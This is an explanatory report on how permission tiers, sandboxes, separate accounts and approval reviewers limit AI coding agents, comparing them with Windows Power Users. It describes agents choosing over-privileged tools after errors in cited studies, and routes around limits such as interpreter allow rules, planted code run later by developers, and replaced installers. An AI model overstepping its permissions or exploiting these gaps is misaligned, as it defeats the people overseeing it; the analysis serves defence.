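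### Release, withdrawal and return

In its May 2025 article, Microsoft described the hidden account as "making elevation a security boundary" and said it wanted to turn the feature on by default very soon. Treating elevation as a boundary went well beyond what Microsoft had offered with UAC, because a way around it would count as a vulnerability for Microsoft to fix.

A researcher at Google Project Zero found nine ways past the feature, and Microsoft has since fixed all of them.

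Microsoft first released Administrator Protection in an optional update in October 2025 but had disabled it by 1 December. Project Zero attributed this to an application compatibility problem that was unlikely to be related to its research. In a note dated 23 January 2026, Microsoft referred to a "reliability issue" and promised to bring the feature back in a later release.

Microsoft began the new rollout on 27 August 2026, but without the original promise of a security boundary. The update's notes, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), state that Administrator Protection "is not classified as a formal security boundary". They describe it as hardening Windows against attempts to gain higher rights, and give no reason for the change.

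The new wording matters most for undiscovered flaws. Microsoft fixed the nine earlier ones after presenting the feature as a boundary, so those fixes are weak evidence of how quickly it would fix a tenth. A company can no longer assume that Microsoft will fix such flaws, though it may still choose to, since its servicing policy also covers some security features that are not boundaries.

Microsoft's current documentation, *Administrator protection* (2026), still states that the changes "ensure that no one can access or tamper with" elevated sessions without authorisation. This describes the feature's purpose, but the release notes are the better guide to what Microsoft guarantees.

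Administrator Protection is also part of Windows 11 version 26H2, which Microsoft released on 29 September 2026. *Windows 11 Version 26H2 Availability Expands to All Eligible PCs* (Giret, 2026) reported that by 19 November this version was rolling out to every eligible computer. According to Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026), the feature is off by default, and administrators can enable it through Group Policy or Intune, the company's device management service.

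Administrator Protection does not yet cover Windows Server or the Windows computers that Microsoft hosts in its cloud. Microsoft recommends giving people standard accounts on the hosted computers. On an ordinary Windows 11 PC, unless somebody has enabled it, an administrator still works with two identities that share one account and one profile, as on Vista.

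## Agent tiers set by rules, sandboxes and separate accounts

Most permission settings for AI agents are closer to Power Users membership than to elevation, which gives one program full administrator rights for a single run. The agent keeps the same middle tier until somebody changes it. Some of these tiers are rules that the agent's own software applies. Others use a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network a program can reach, or give the agent its own Windows account.

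For most of these tiers, full control means control of the user's account, not of the whole machine.

### Allow rules in Claude Code

When Claude Code asks permission to run a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), the user can approve it once or save an allow rule, which lets the agent run matching commands without asking again. A rule can cover every command that starts with a given program's name, such as `python`.

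Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. It says 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, which it calls "essentially equivalent in practice". The more natural reading is that all three figures are shares of active users, in which case about 97% of the people who wrote rules had given the agent free use of the shell. The 5% and 43% could also be shares of the people who wrote rules, in which case 48% of them, or about 24% of active users, had done so.

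An interpreter, such as Python, is a program that carries out instructions written in a programming language. An attacker gains little from permission to run a calculator, which can only calculate, but a few lines of Python can delete a folder, send a file to a website or start the shell itself.

Suppose a user has a rule that lets Claude Code run Python without approval, but no such rule for the command that deletes files. Claude Code prompts the user before it runs the delete command, but not before it runs a line of Python that deletes the same files. The operating system allows both because they run under the user's account with the same token. The rule nominally permits one program, but in effect it lets the agent do anything the account is permitted to do.

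Rules for other programs can be just as broad. A test runner executes the test files in a project, so an agent that may edit those files and has a rule allowing the test runner can run any code by putting it in a test. This is the same kind of path as the one from the Clerk account to the Reports account in the office example. A rule for a command that only lists the contents of a folder gives the agent little beyond the ability to see that list.

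Anthropic's figures do not show how many users understood what they had allowed. Some developers probably wrote a Python rule knowing that it removed most of the protection. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. Someone who switches off every check knows that no limit remains, but a list with a single rule for Python still looks like a restriction. Some companies made a similar mistake when they took Power Users membership for a security measure.

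In Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions. Allow rules take effect before this check, so a rule allowing Python commands would let all of them skip it. Auto mode therefore disables any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code and keeps the narrower ones.

But it leaves the user's settings file unchanged, so the broad rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, but people who had already chosen a different default could keep it, and for them a rule for Python still permits everything.

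### Codex's three sandbox modes

An allow rule determines whether the agent has to ask, and has no effect once a command is running. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, also has approval settings, but it combines them with a sandbox that restricts commands while they run. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three common modes:

| Mode | What Codex can do |
|---|---|
| Read-only | Read files, but not edit them or run commands without approval |
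| Workspace-write | Read files, edit those in the workspace and run routine local commands |
| Danger-full-access | Work without any sandbox restrictions |

Workspace-write is the default for local work. The workspace consists of the folder where the user starts Codex, temporary folders and any others the user adds. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends workspace-write only for folders under version control, which records earlier states of a project so that people can go back to them. It recommends read-only for other folders.

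The restrictions also apply to every program that Codex starts, including interpreters, package managers and test runners. Python can still run any code, but the operating system blocks changes to files outside the workspace. Access to an interpreter therefore doesn't give the agent all of the account's permissions, which it would under an allow rule alone.

Codex can read far more than it can change. By default it can open files almost anywhere on the computer, although users can make particular files or folders unreadable. Private files stay private mainly because network access is off by default in workspace-write mode, so an agent that reads a file of passwords can't upload it from a sandboxed command.

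A user may turn on network access so that Codex can install a package. Unless the user also enables a filter, the agent's commands can then connect to any site, so an agent that can read a private file can also publish it. This greatly increases the tier's effective authority, even though no file permission has changed. With the filter on, commands can reach only the sites that the user lists.

Web search is a separate tool that by default returns results from an index OpenAI maintains, so web text reaches the agent even when its commands have no network access. OpenAI advises users to treat that text as untrusted.

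Users can also write rules that let particular commands run outside the sandbox, and OpenAI often prefers these to loosening the limits in general. But such rules can have the same fault as Claude Code's allow rules. If a rule exempted Python, or a test runner whose tests Codex could edit, Codex could run any code with the user's full rights.

How much authority a mode gives an agent also depends on the environment the agent runs in. OpenAI suggests that people who already run Codex inside a container, a closed-off software environment, can select the danger-full-access mode and let the container set the limits. Full access then means access to everything in the container. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could still steal whatever is there, including the user's Codex credentials, and recommends this arrangement only for trusted projects.

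### Files that other people and programs run

A sandbox controls the agent's own commands, but not what happens to the files it leaves behind. Suppose a developer asks Codex to correct the way an online shop displays dates:

1. Codex edits the shop's code and one of its tests. Its commands can't write outside the workspace or use the network.
2. The developer runs the tests in an ordinary command window. The files that Codex edited now run with the developer's token and no sandbox.
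3. The developer sends the work to a company server, which builds the shop and publishes it under an account that can change the live site.

The code Codex wrote runs with more rights at each step. The graph of accounts has an arrow from the agent to the developer and another from the developer to the server. This is harmless if the code is good. But if the agent has made a serious error or followed instructions an attacker planted, the sandbox protects the developer only until the second step.

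Codex closes some of the less visible routes of this kind. In workspace-write, three folders inside the workspace stay read-only, along with everything in them:

| Protected folder | What it can contain |
|---|---|
| `.git` | The project's history, and scripts that the version control program Git runs automatically |
| `.codex` | Settings for Codex itself |
| `.agents` | Instructions and skills that agents load |

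Codex protects the last two if they already exist as folders. Git's automatic scripts are a particular risk because they run under the developer's account and don't appear among the ordinary changes to a project. An agent that could edit its own settings might be able to loosen the limits on its next session. Because the `.git` folder is read-only, the agent also can't record changes in the project's history from inside the sandbox.

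OpenAI could not protect the rest of the project this way, because the agent's purpose is to edit it. Microsoft had the same problem with the Power Users group, whose members were supposed to install programs that other people would run.

OpenAI instead advises developers to keep the agent's work on a separate branch, save often so that they can go back, and review its changes as they would a colleague's. A reviewer who understands a change can establish that it is harmless, which the sandbox can't do. But this protection depends on how well the reviewer reads the change, and a long change in unfamiliar code is hard to check.

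The order also matters, because a developer who runs the tests before reading them has already executed the agent's code. Codex can run the tests inside its sandbox, and OpenAI provides a command that lets users run their own programs under the same restrictions. OpenAI offers the command as a way to see how the sandbox behaves, but it would also let a developer try unread code more safely. The server in the third step would still need its own limits.

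### How Codex uses separate accounts on Windows

Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex had no Windows sandbox when he joined its engineering team in September 2025. Users either approved nearly every command, including those that only read files, or gave the agent full access.

Wiesen considered three tools that Windows already had, including AppContainer and Windows Sandbox. AppContainer, the built-in sandbox for apps, suits programs whose needs are known in advance, but a programming agent may use almost any tool. Windows Sandbox provides a disposable virtual machine, but the agent has to work on the user's real files, and home editions of Windows don't include it.

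The third possibility was to run Codex at the low integrity level, which would stop it from changing most files, and to mark the developer's workspace as low integrity so that Codex could still write there. But this would also have let every other low-integrity program on the computer, the least trusted kind, write to the workspace.

OpenAI's first design used a restricted form of the user's own token. Windows identifies accounts and groups by security identifiers, and OpenAI created an extra one, named sandbox-write, that belongs to no person. When a program with this kind of token tries to change a file, Windows makes two checks:

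write allowed = (the account may write) and (an identifier on the restricted list may write)

The restricted list contains sandbox-write, the current logon session and Everyone. The table shows the results of this first design's checks on four folders that the user can normally change.

| Folder | May the account write? | May an identifier on the list write? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project | Yes | Yes, sandbox-write | Allowed |
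| The project's `.git` folder | Yes | No, Codex denies it to sandbox-write | Refused |
| The user's private letters | Yes | No | Refused |
| A folder open to Everyone | Yes | Yes, Everyone | Allowed |

This worked for files but not for the network. Without administrator rights, OpenAI could not add suitable firewall rules, so it changed settings that many programs check before they connect. Any program that ignored those settings could still go online. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" and writes that hostile code could easily get around it.

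The current design creates two local accounts, one for offline commands and one for online commands. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing connections from the offline account. Codex still runs under the user's account. A small helper program starts each command under one of the two sandbox accounts, with the same restricted list as before. An administrator must approve the setup because it adds accounts and firewall rules.

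A new account can't normally read another person's files. OpenAI wanted the sandbox accounts to be able to read whatever the user could, so the setup also grants them access to the user's profile and other common folders. The separate accounts therefore strengthen the network limits but don't keep the user's documents private from the agent.

Some companies block account creation or firewall changes. Codex can then fall back on the first design, which OpenAI's *Windows* describes as weaker but still useful. Two employees can therefore both use workspace-write while only one is restricted by a firewall rule. An administrator who wants to know how well the tier is enforced has to check which sandbox each computer uses.

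Folders open to Everyone are a problem in both designs. OpenAI says their permissions are too broad for the sandbox to protect them fully, and Codex may warn the user about them. Everyone is on the restricted list, so these folders pass both checks, as the last row of the table shows.

The danger depends on what the folder contains. If it holds a program that runs under Local System, as the security product on Russinovich's machine did, a process in the sandbox could use it to gain full control of the computer. OpenAI tells users to remove the excess access where appropriate, or to ask their IT department.

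### Windows accounts for agents

In October 2025 Microsoft announced that Windows would provide accounts for agents. The first to use them was Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls in the user's programs. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), each agent works under a separate standard account, and users can share files with it as they would with a relative or colleague who uses the same PC. An administrator's agent doesn't automatically get administrator rights.

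The agent works in what Microsoft calls an agent workspace, which in the preview was a separate Windows session with its own desktop. This limits how much of the user's desktop the agent can see, and Windows can record the agent's actions separately from the user's.

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists six of the user's folders that an agent can read and change: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the December 2025 version, Windows asks for consent by default when an agent requests access to these folders. For each agent, the user can always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it. The choice covers all six folders together, so a user who always allows access so that an agent can sort photographs also gives it access to Documents.

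Microsoft's principles also state that an agent must never receive more rights than the user who started it. An agent with exactly the user's rights would satisfy this rule, but the separate account and the restricted folders keep the agent below that level.

Besides the six folders, the agent can open any folder available to all authenticated users and use programs installed for everyone on the computer. A user can limit access to a program by installing it only for certain people or agents. If another company's software gives too many accounts access to its folders, the agent has the same access to them as any other standard account.

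Write access to Downloads and Desktop could also give an agent a way to run code in the user's account. People keep installers in Downloads and open programs from the Desktop. If the agent replaced one of these files with a harmful one, the replacement would run with the user's rights when the user opened it. A replaced installer would run with an administrator's rights if the user approved the elevation prompt.

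This attack works only if someone with more rights opens the file, as with the Start menu shortcuts that Power Users could alter. Windows may still stop a known harmful program, and an unsigned one may look suspicious in the prompt. But the separate account doesn't prevent the attack, because the user has allowed the agent to change those folders. An agent with access only to Music and Pictures would have far fewer opportunities for it.

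### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC, in June 2026. With this toolkit, a developer specifies which files and network destinations an agent's code may use, and Windows enforces the limits. The same kind of policy is meant to work with several degrees of isolation:

| Option | How it separates the agent from the user | Status in June 2026 |
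|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Restricts a process within the user's own environment | Early preview |
| Session isolation | Uses a separate account and session, away from the user's desktop and clipboard | Early preview, without an interactive desktop |
| Linux containers | Runs Linux tools in a restricted environment on Windows | Planned |
| Micro-VM | Runs the agent in a small virtual machine | Planned |
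| Windows 365 for Agents | Runs the agent on a separate PC in Microsoft's cloud | Available, with MXC to follow |

Process isolation is the fastest and suits programming agents, which run many short commands. GitHub's command-line agent was already using it. Microsoft recommends micro-VMs for riskier work, such as running untrusted code, and notes research showing that AI models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes. Processes on the same computer share one Windows kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let an agent escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who took control of it would still have to break through the layer that separates the virtual machine from the rest of the computer.

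Stronger isolation does not narrow a permissive policy. If an agent in a micro-VM may edit a project on the user's PC, and the user later runs that project outside the virtual machine, the agent's code can still run with the permissions of the user's account.

The preview was also less complete than the announcement suggested. Microsoft wrote that process isolation would restrict access to network destinations outside the policy. But according to the feature list published with the code, the Windows version could not yet block outgoing connections or filter them by destination, although it could use a proxy. It could not exclude particular folders either. Microsoft warned that some policies the toolkit generated were "overly permissive", and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently".

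MXC became generally available in October 2026. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that companies would "soon" be able to manage MXC's process containers through Intune. According to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026), the micro-VM option was still experimental. General availability does not by itself make a container a security boundary under Microsoft's servicing criteria.

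The October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent that has to update a website. The agent may change the website's code and read the live server's settings, but it may not change those settings, even if it decides that would be quickest. The agent doesn't control the policy that sets these limits, so it can't grant itself more access.

This stops the agent from changing the settings directly. But if the live server runs the website's code under an account that can edit the settings, the agent could include code that makes the forbidden change. To prevent this, the company would also have to run the website under an account that can't edit the settings, or review the code before publishing it.

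MXC can contain part of an agent rather than all of it. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a programming agent that runs in the user's session, where only its tool calls and the code it executes can run inside containers. The program that starts those containers then has the user's rights, as Codex does on Windows, and the tier depends on that program working correctly.

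Rights on outside services need separate limits. As CodeReport Global points out, a local sandbox can stop a program from reaching a service but can't control what an account on that service may do. If an agent can connect to a company's code-hosting site with an administrator's login, it has an administrator's rights there, even if it can open only one folder on the PC.

### What the makers promise to repair

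Of these tiers, the agent workspace came with the clearest security commitment. When Microsoft announced it, the company said the workspace was built on recognised security boundaries, which it would defend under its servicing criteria. If a flaw let an agent break out of its account into the user's, Microsoft would ordinarily treat it as a vulnerability. The commitment would not help a user whose agent used its write permission to put a harmful file in Downloads, because Windows would have worked as intended.

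The table compares what each maker has promised.

| Tier | What it limits | Who enforces it | What the maker promises to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow rules in Claude Code | Which commands run without a question | Claude Code | No commitment in Anthropic's announcement of auto mode as the default |
| Workspace-write in Codex | Changes outside the workspace and to protected folders, and network access | The operating system, as Codex configures it | No commitment in *Sandbox*; OpenAI asks users to correct folders open to Everyone |
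| Windows agent account and workspace | Access to the user's files and desktop | Windows | Breaches of the security boundaries on which Microsoft built the workspace |
| MXC preview, June 2026 | Files, network and desktop access, as far as the chosen option supports it | Windows, under the developer's policy | Overly permissive policies before general release, but Microsoft recognised no profile as a security boundary |

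## Agent tiers that rely on approval of each action

Some agent tiers leave the agent technically able to do almost anything its user's account can do, but require a reviewer to approve each action that might be risky before the agent takes it. How well such a tier works depends on how often the reviewer makes the right decision.

### A person, a second model or a sandbox

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user approves or rejects most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network before they run. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Neither mode changes what a command can access once it is running. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can restrict that access by adding a sandbox or another form of isolation.

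Codex runs commands inside its sandbox without review and asks for approval when a command has to go outside. The user reviews these requests by default but can choose to have a separate agent review them instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewing agent as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. But an approved command runs outside those limits, so Codex can reach anything its reviewer approves.

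Suppose an agent tries to delete a folder outside the project it is working on:

| Arrangement | What happens | What it would take for the deletion to go ahead wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| User approval | The agent asks and the user answers | The user says yes without noticing the danger |
| Automated review | A second model allows or blocks the command | The model misjudges the command |
| Sandbox with no exceptions | The operating system refuses | The sandbox has a flaw or its settings are too broad |

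### What Anthropic found about human approval

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts does not by itself show carelessness. As Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which a careful reviewer would also approve. Anthropic contrasts this rate with users' rejection of 39% of plans, the outlines that Claude Code presents before it starts editing. People clearly read and refuse some of what an agent proposes. However, a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the contrast is weak evidence about how many dangerous commands people miss.

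Measuring that required prompts known to be dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran when a tester did.

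Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six of the 116 that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, and let 110 through. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so adding a second reviewer helped even less than the separate rates would suggest.

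The testers worked in a test environment, so they had no files of their own to lose, and some may have cared mainly about finishing a paid task. A developer working on a live database would probably look more carefully. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in an article announcing that the product would become the default. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how developers behave at work. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to low stakes, because testers had as little at stake at the beginning as at the end.

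Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm from actions that users had not explicitly asked for, on a scale from 0 (a fully reversible change in the local workspace) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). Actions graded 7 or higher, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

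These users did have something to lose. But Anthropic did not randomly assign them to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

### Independent studies of approval

Other researchers have found that people catch more than 13.6% of bad requests, but still far from all of them. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 agent requests each. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Half of all the requests were unsafe, so these volunteers had much more reason to be suspicious than a developer whose prompts are nearly all routine.

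Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless because the problem lay in earlier steps. In the paper's main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and the file name is unremarkable. Only someone who knows what went into the file can see that the request breaks the user's instruction. An administrator who checked the Clerk and Reports permissions one at a time would have had the same difficulty.

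More information helped volunteers catch unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5% of unsafe requests. An interface that presented the same facts but explained their combined effect lowered this to 24.2%, although the difference could be due to chance. With the best interface, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, which would add almost half an hour a day for someone who answers 100 prompts daily.

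*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

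In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group approved or denied each action and blocked 59.6% of the overreach.

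A second group decided only on actions that an AI model had referred to them. The model referred all seven cases of overreach, but people blocked them just 53.9% of the time. Detecting every problem is of limited use if people then approve the actions. Not every approval was necessarily a mistake, since some people may have been happy for the agent to add $12 of travel insurance.

Yan's third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could have forbidden any of these outright, but they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved about two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

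Developers' descriptions of their own habits fit these results. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee complained that agents were supposed to save time, but "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

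Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent produced. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, to account for the possibility that heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts.

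When a reviewer misses dangerous actions, asking them to approve more actions can make the problem worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention and makes them more likely to approve the next one carelessly. Safety is therefore greatest when the system asks about only some actions, and a system that sends a person five hundred actions a day may protect them less than one that sends five.

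### Automated review as the default

Automated review is meant to avoid this fatigue. When the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. Software therefore makes many of the judgements that Johansson thought only the user could make.

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and made it generally available on 10 July. Since 14 August, it has been the usual default for interactive sessions on every plan, in the terminal and in VS Code. OpenAI introduced its reviewing agent for Codex as an option in April 2026. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that its similar feature blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. About 7% of chats in that mode interrupt the user at least once.

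Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI presents automated review as a guarantee. Anthropic writes that auto mode reduces risk for most users but "does not eliminate risk", and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. At launch, Anthropic also advised using the feature in isolated environments. OpenAI says its version is "not a deterministic security guarantee".

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes using a model instead of fixed rules to review actions as giving up determinism for expressivity. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time but cannot consider what the user asked for. A model can allow a deletion the user requested and block the same deletion otherwise, but it will sometimes be wrong.

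The programmer Simon Willison accepted in August 2026 that auto mode was better than constant prompts. He pointed out that it had still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

### Lowering frequency and limiting reach

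Willison prefers to limit what an agent can reach, whereas a reviewer makes harmful actions less frequent. However good the reviewer is, the agent's effective authority includes everything the reviewer might approve by mistake. If that includes full control of the user's account, the tier does not limit the agent's authority.

A small calculation shows why a low miss rate is not the same as a limit. Let *m* be the chance that the reviewer misses a dangerous action, and *k* the number of dangerous actions the agent attempts. If *m* is the same for every attempt and each outcome is independent of the others, then:

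chance that at least one gets through = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*

Auto mode missed about 11% of the commands in Anthropic's study. At that rate, the chance of stopping ten dangerous attempts in a row is 0.89^10, or about 31%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 69%. The table also includes a hypothetical reviewer that misses 1%.

| Dangerous attempts | At least one gets through, 11% missed | At least one gets through, 1% missed |
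|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5% |
| 10 | 69% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.7% | 39% |

The better reviewer goes much longer before the first failure, but the chance of at least one failure still approaches certainty as attempts accumulate. A person who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, would let through an average of between eight and nine of the first ten.

The independence assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. If an agent repeats the same command, the reviewer will probably give the same answer, so ten attempts may be little riskier than one. The risk is closer to the table's figures if the agent tries something different after each refusal, and would be higher if the agent got better at finding actions the reviewer approves. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user and Codex stops the agent's current turn, which limits how many attempts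 an agent can make in a row.

By contrast, a sandbox with no network access blocks an agent's fiftieth attempt to upload a file for the same reason it blocked the first. The agent could still escape through a flaw or a badly chosen exception, but repeating a forbidden action does not improve its chances.

Stricter instructions to the reviewer do not remove this difference. Anthropic has designed auto mode never to approve certain kinds of action, such as sending secrets to an outside destination, but the reviewer still has to recognise when an action is of that kind.

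### When frequency may be enough

For many users, however, the frequency of harm may matter most. Expected harm is roughly the number of dangerous attempts, times the share that the reviewer misses, times the average damage from each missed attempt. If dangerous attempts are rare and most damage is easy to undo, the total can be small even though the agent could in theory do anything.

There is some evidence for both conditions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used an AI model to classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and judged only 0.8% of the actions irreversible. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of Codex at OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to the automated reviewer, which denied seven. If all seven were dangerous and the reviewer caught 89% of dangerous actions,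 as auto mode did in Anthropic's study, it would have missed fewer than one dangerous action in the 10,000.

A developer who keeps a project under version control, with backups, may reasonably accept an occasional deleted file in return for an agent that can work alone for hours. Users can also supervise an agent by interrupting it when needed instead of approving each action. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Intervening late works well when the user can still undo the agent's actions.

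It works badly for the remaining 0.8%, which is about 8,000 actions in a sample of that size. A backup can restore a deleted file, but nobody can take back a password that an agent has sent to a stranger. Dangerous attempts also may not stay rare, because an attacker who places instructions where many agents will read them can produce thousands of attempts and may need only one to succeed.

Restricting what an agent can reach can reduce the harm from a reviewer's mistakes. If a sandbox keeps the agent away from live databases, passwords and the network, a developer can reverse most of the actions left for review. OpenAI recommends using its reviewer alongside a well-designed sandbox, not in place of one. Developers seem to want something similar. Wu and colleagues asked them what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, and in more than half of the responses, developers wanted agents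 that were bounded, observable or reversible.

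## Where an agent differs from a Power User

The case against the Power Users group rests on four premises, none of which is specific to Windows:

1. The tier lets its holder change things that more privileged parties run or trust.
2. One of those parties will run or trust them.
3. Nobody can police everything that third parties add to the system.
4. The holder will take the opening.

The conclusion is that the tier amounts to full control.

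A tier is unbounded if its holder can change what an administrator later runs, whether or not the holder does so. The holder's choice affects how much harm follows, so a company with honest staff and no malware could have used an unbounded tier for years without noticing. The premise about third parties explains why Microsoft could not fix the group by correcting one permission at a time.

### What agents change and who runs it

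Programming agents fit the precedent closely, because developers run the agents' code with more rights than the sandbox allows. A Power User who altered a program might have waited months for an administrator to run it, whereas a developer often runs an agent's code within minutes.

An agent that can only read doesn't give anyone a program or script to run, but people may still trust what it tells them. If it leaves a clause out of a contract summary, its user may sign something they would otherwise have refused. That could harm the user, but it doesn't give the agent control of their account.

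Some outside services offer a shorter route to full control. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) analysed the published permission tables for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach a company's Microsoft 365 data and settings. In those tables, either of two permissions lets a program list and create permission grants, the records of what each program may access on users' behalf. One permission covers 355 of the interface's operations and the other only 11. Even with the narrower one, an agent could give other programs access they did not have, much as if it could edit the membership of the Administrators group, and nobody else would have to run anything.

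### Tools from third parties

Russinovich's point about the software that Power Users installed also applies to agents' tools. Agents gain new abilities through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets them discover and call tools from outside developers. Programs called MCP servers provide these tools. Yan points out that no central authority checks whether a tool's name and description fully match its effects.

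*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examined 2,562 MCP plugins and found that 1,438 used network functions and 1,237 used system resources. Some plugins need this access, for example to fetch web pages. But they typically ran directly on the user's computer with little or no isolation, so a malicious or faulty plugin could do a lot of damage.

An agent's tools can also change after the user has accepted them. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), almost all applications that connect agents to MCP servers enabled new tools automatically. If an update added a tool for deleting repositories, the agent would gain it without the user's knowledge. GitHub's official server had over 90 tools at the time, some of which could delete files.

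Some evidence suggests that automatic checks could help. *AgentBound* (2025) describes a program that generates a manifest for each MCP server, listing the kinds of resource it uses. The paper compares these manifests with human-written ones for 48 servers. The two sets agreed on 787 of 816 entries (96%), but 20 servers had at least one discrepancy. A company could use such a program to examine far more tools than its staff could review. However, a single wrong entry could be serious if it concerned the right to run commands, and even a correct manifest doesn't show whether a tool misuses its access.

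A company can avoid much of the problem by deciding in advance which tools are allowed, as administrators did with drivers in Vista. The premise about third parties is strongest when users can connect any tool they like.

### Whether agents overreach without an attacker

Nobody knows how many Power Users would have made themselves administrators if they had known how. Researchers can measure how often an agent would do so by giving it the same choice hundreds of times.

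*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) tested eleven models on 544 tasks, each with six tools. Any of the tools could complete the task, but three had more power than it required. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. The standard tools do this through the usual personnel system, with its checks and notifications, while one of the stronger tools edits the database directly. Each standard tool returned a temporary error the first time the agent used it.

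Six of the eleven models used a stronger tool in more than 30% of scenarios before trying all the standard ones. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made models more likely to do this. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on eight models, with each tool labelled by how powerful it was. For Qwen3.5-397B, the labels cut the rate of early overreach from 38.4% to 19.1%. But in most of the scenarios that improved, the model tried every standard tool once and then used a stronger one anyway. When the researchers also told it to prefer the least powerful tool, the share of tasks it completed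 without a stronger tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely overreached, but it usually stopped and reported the errors, which left the task unfinished.

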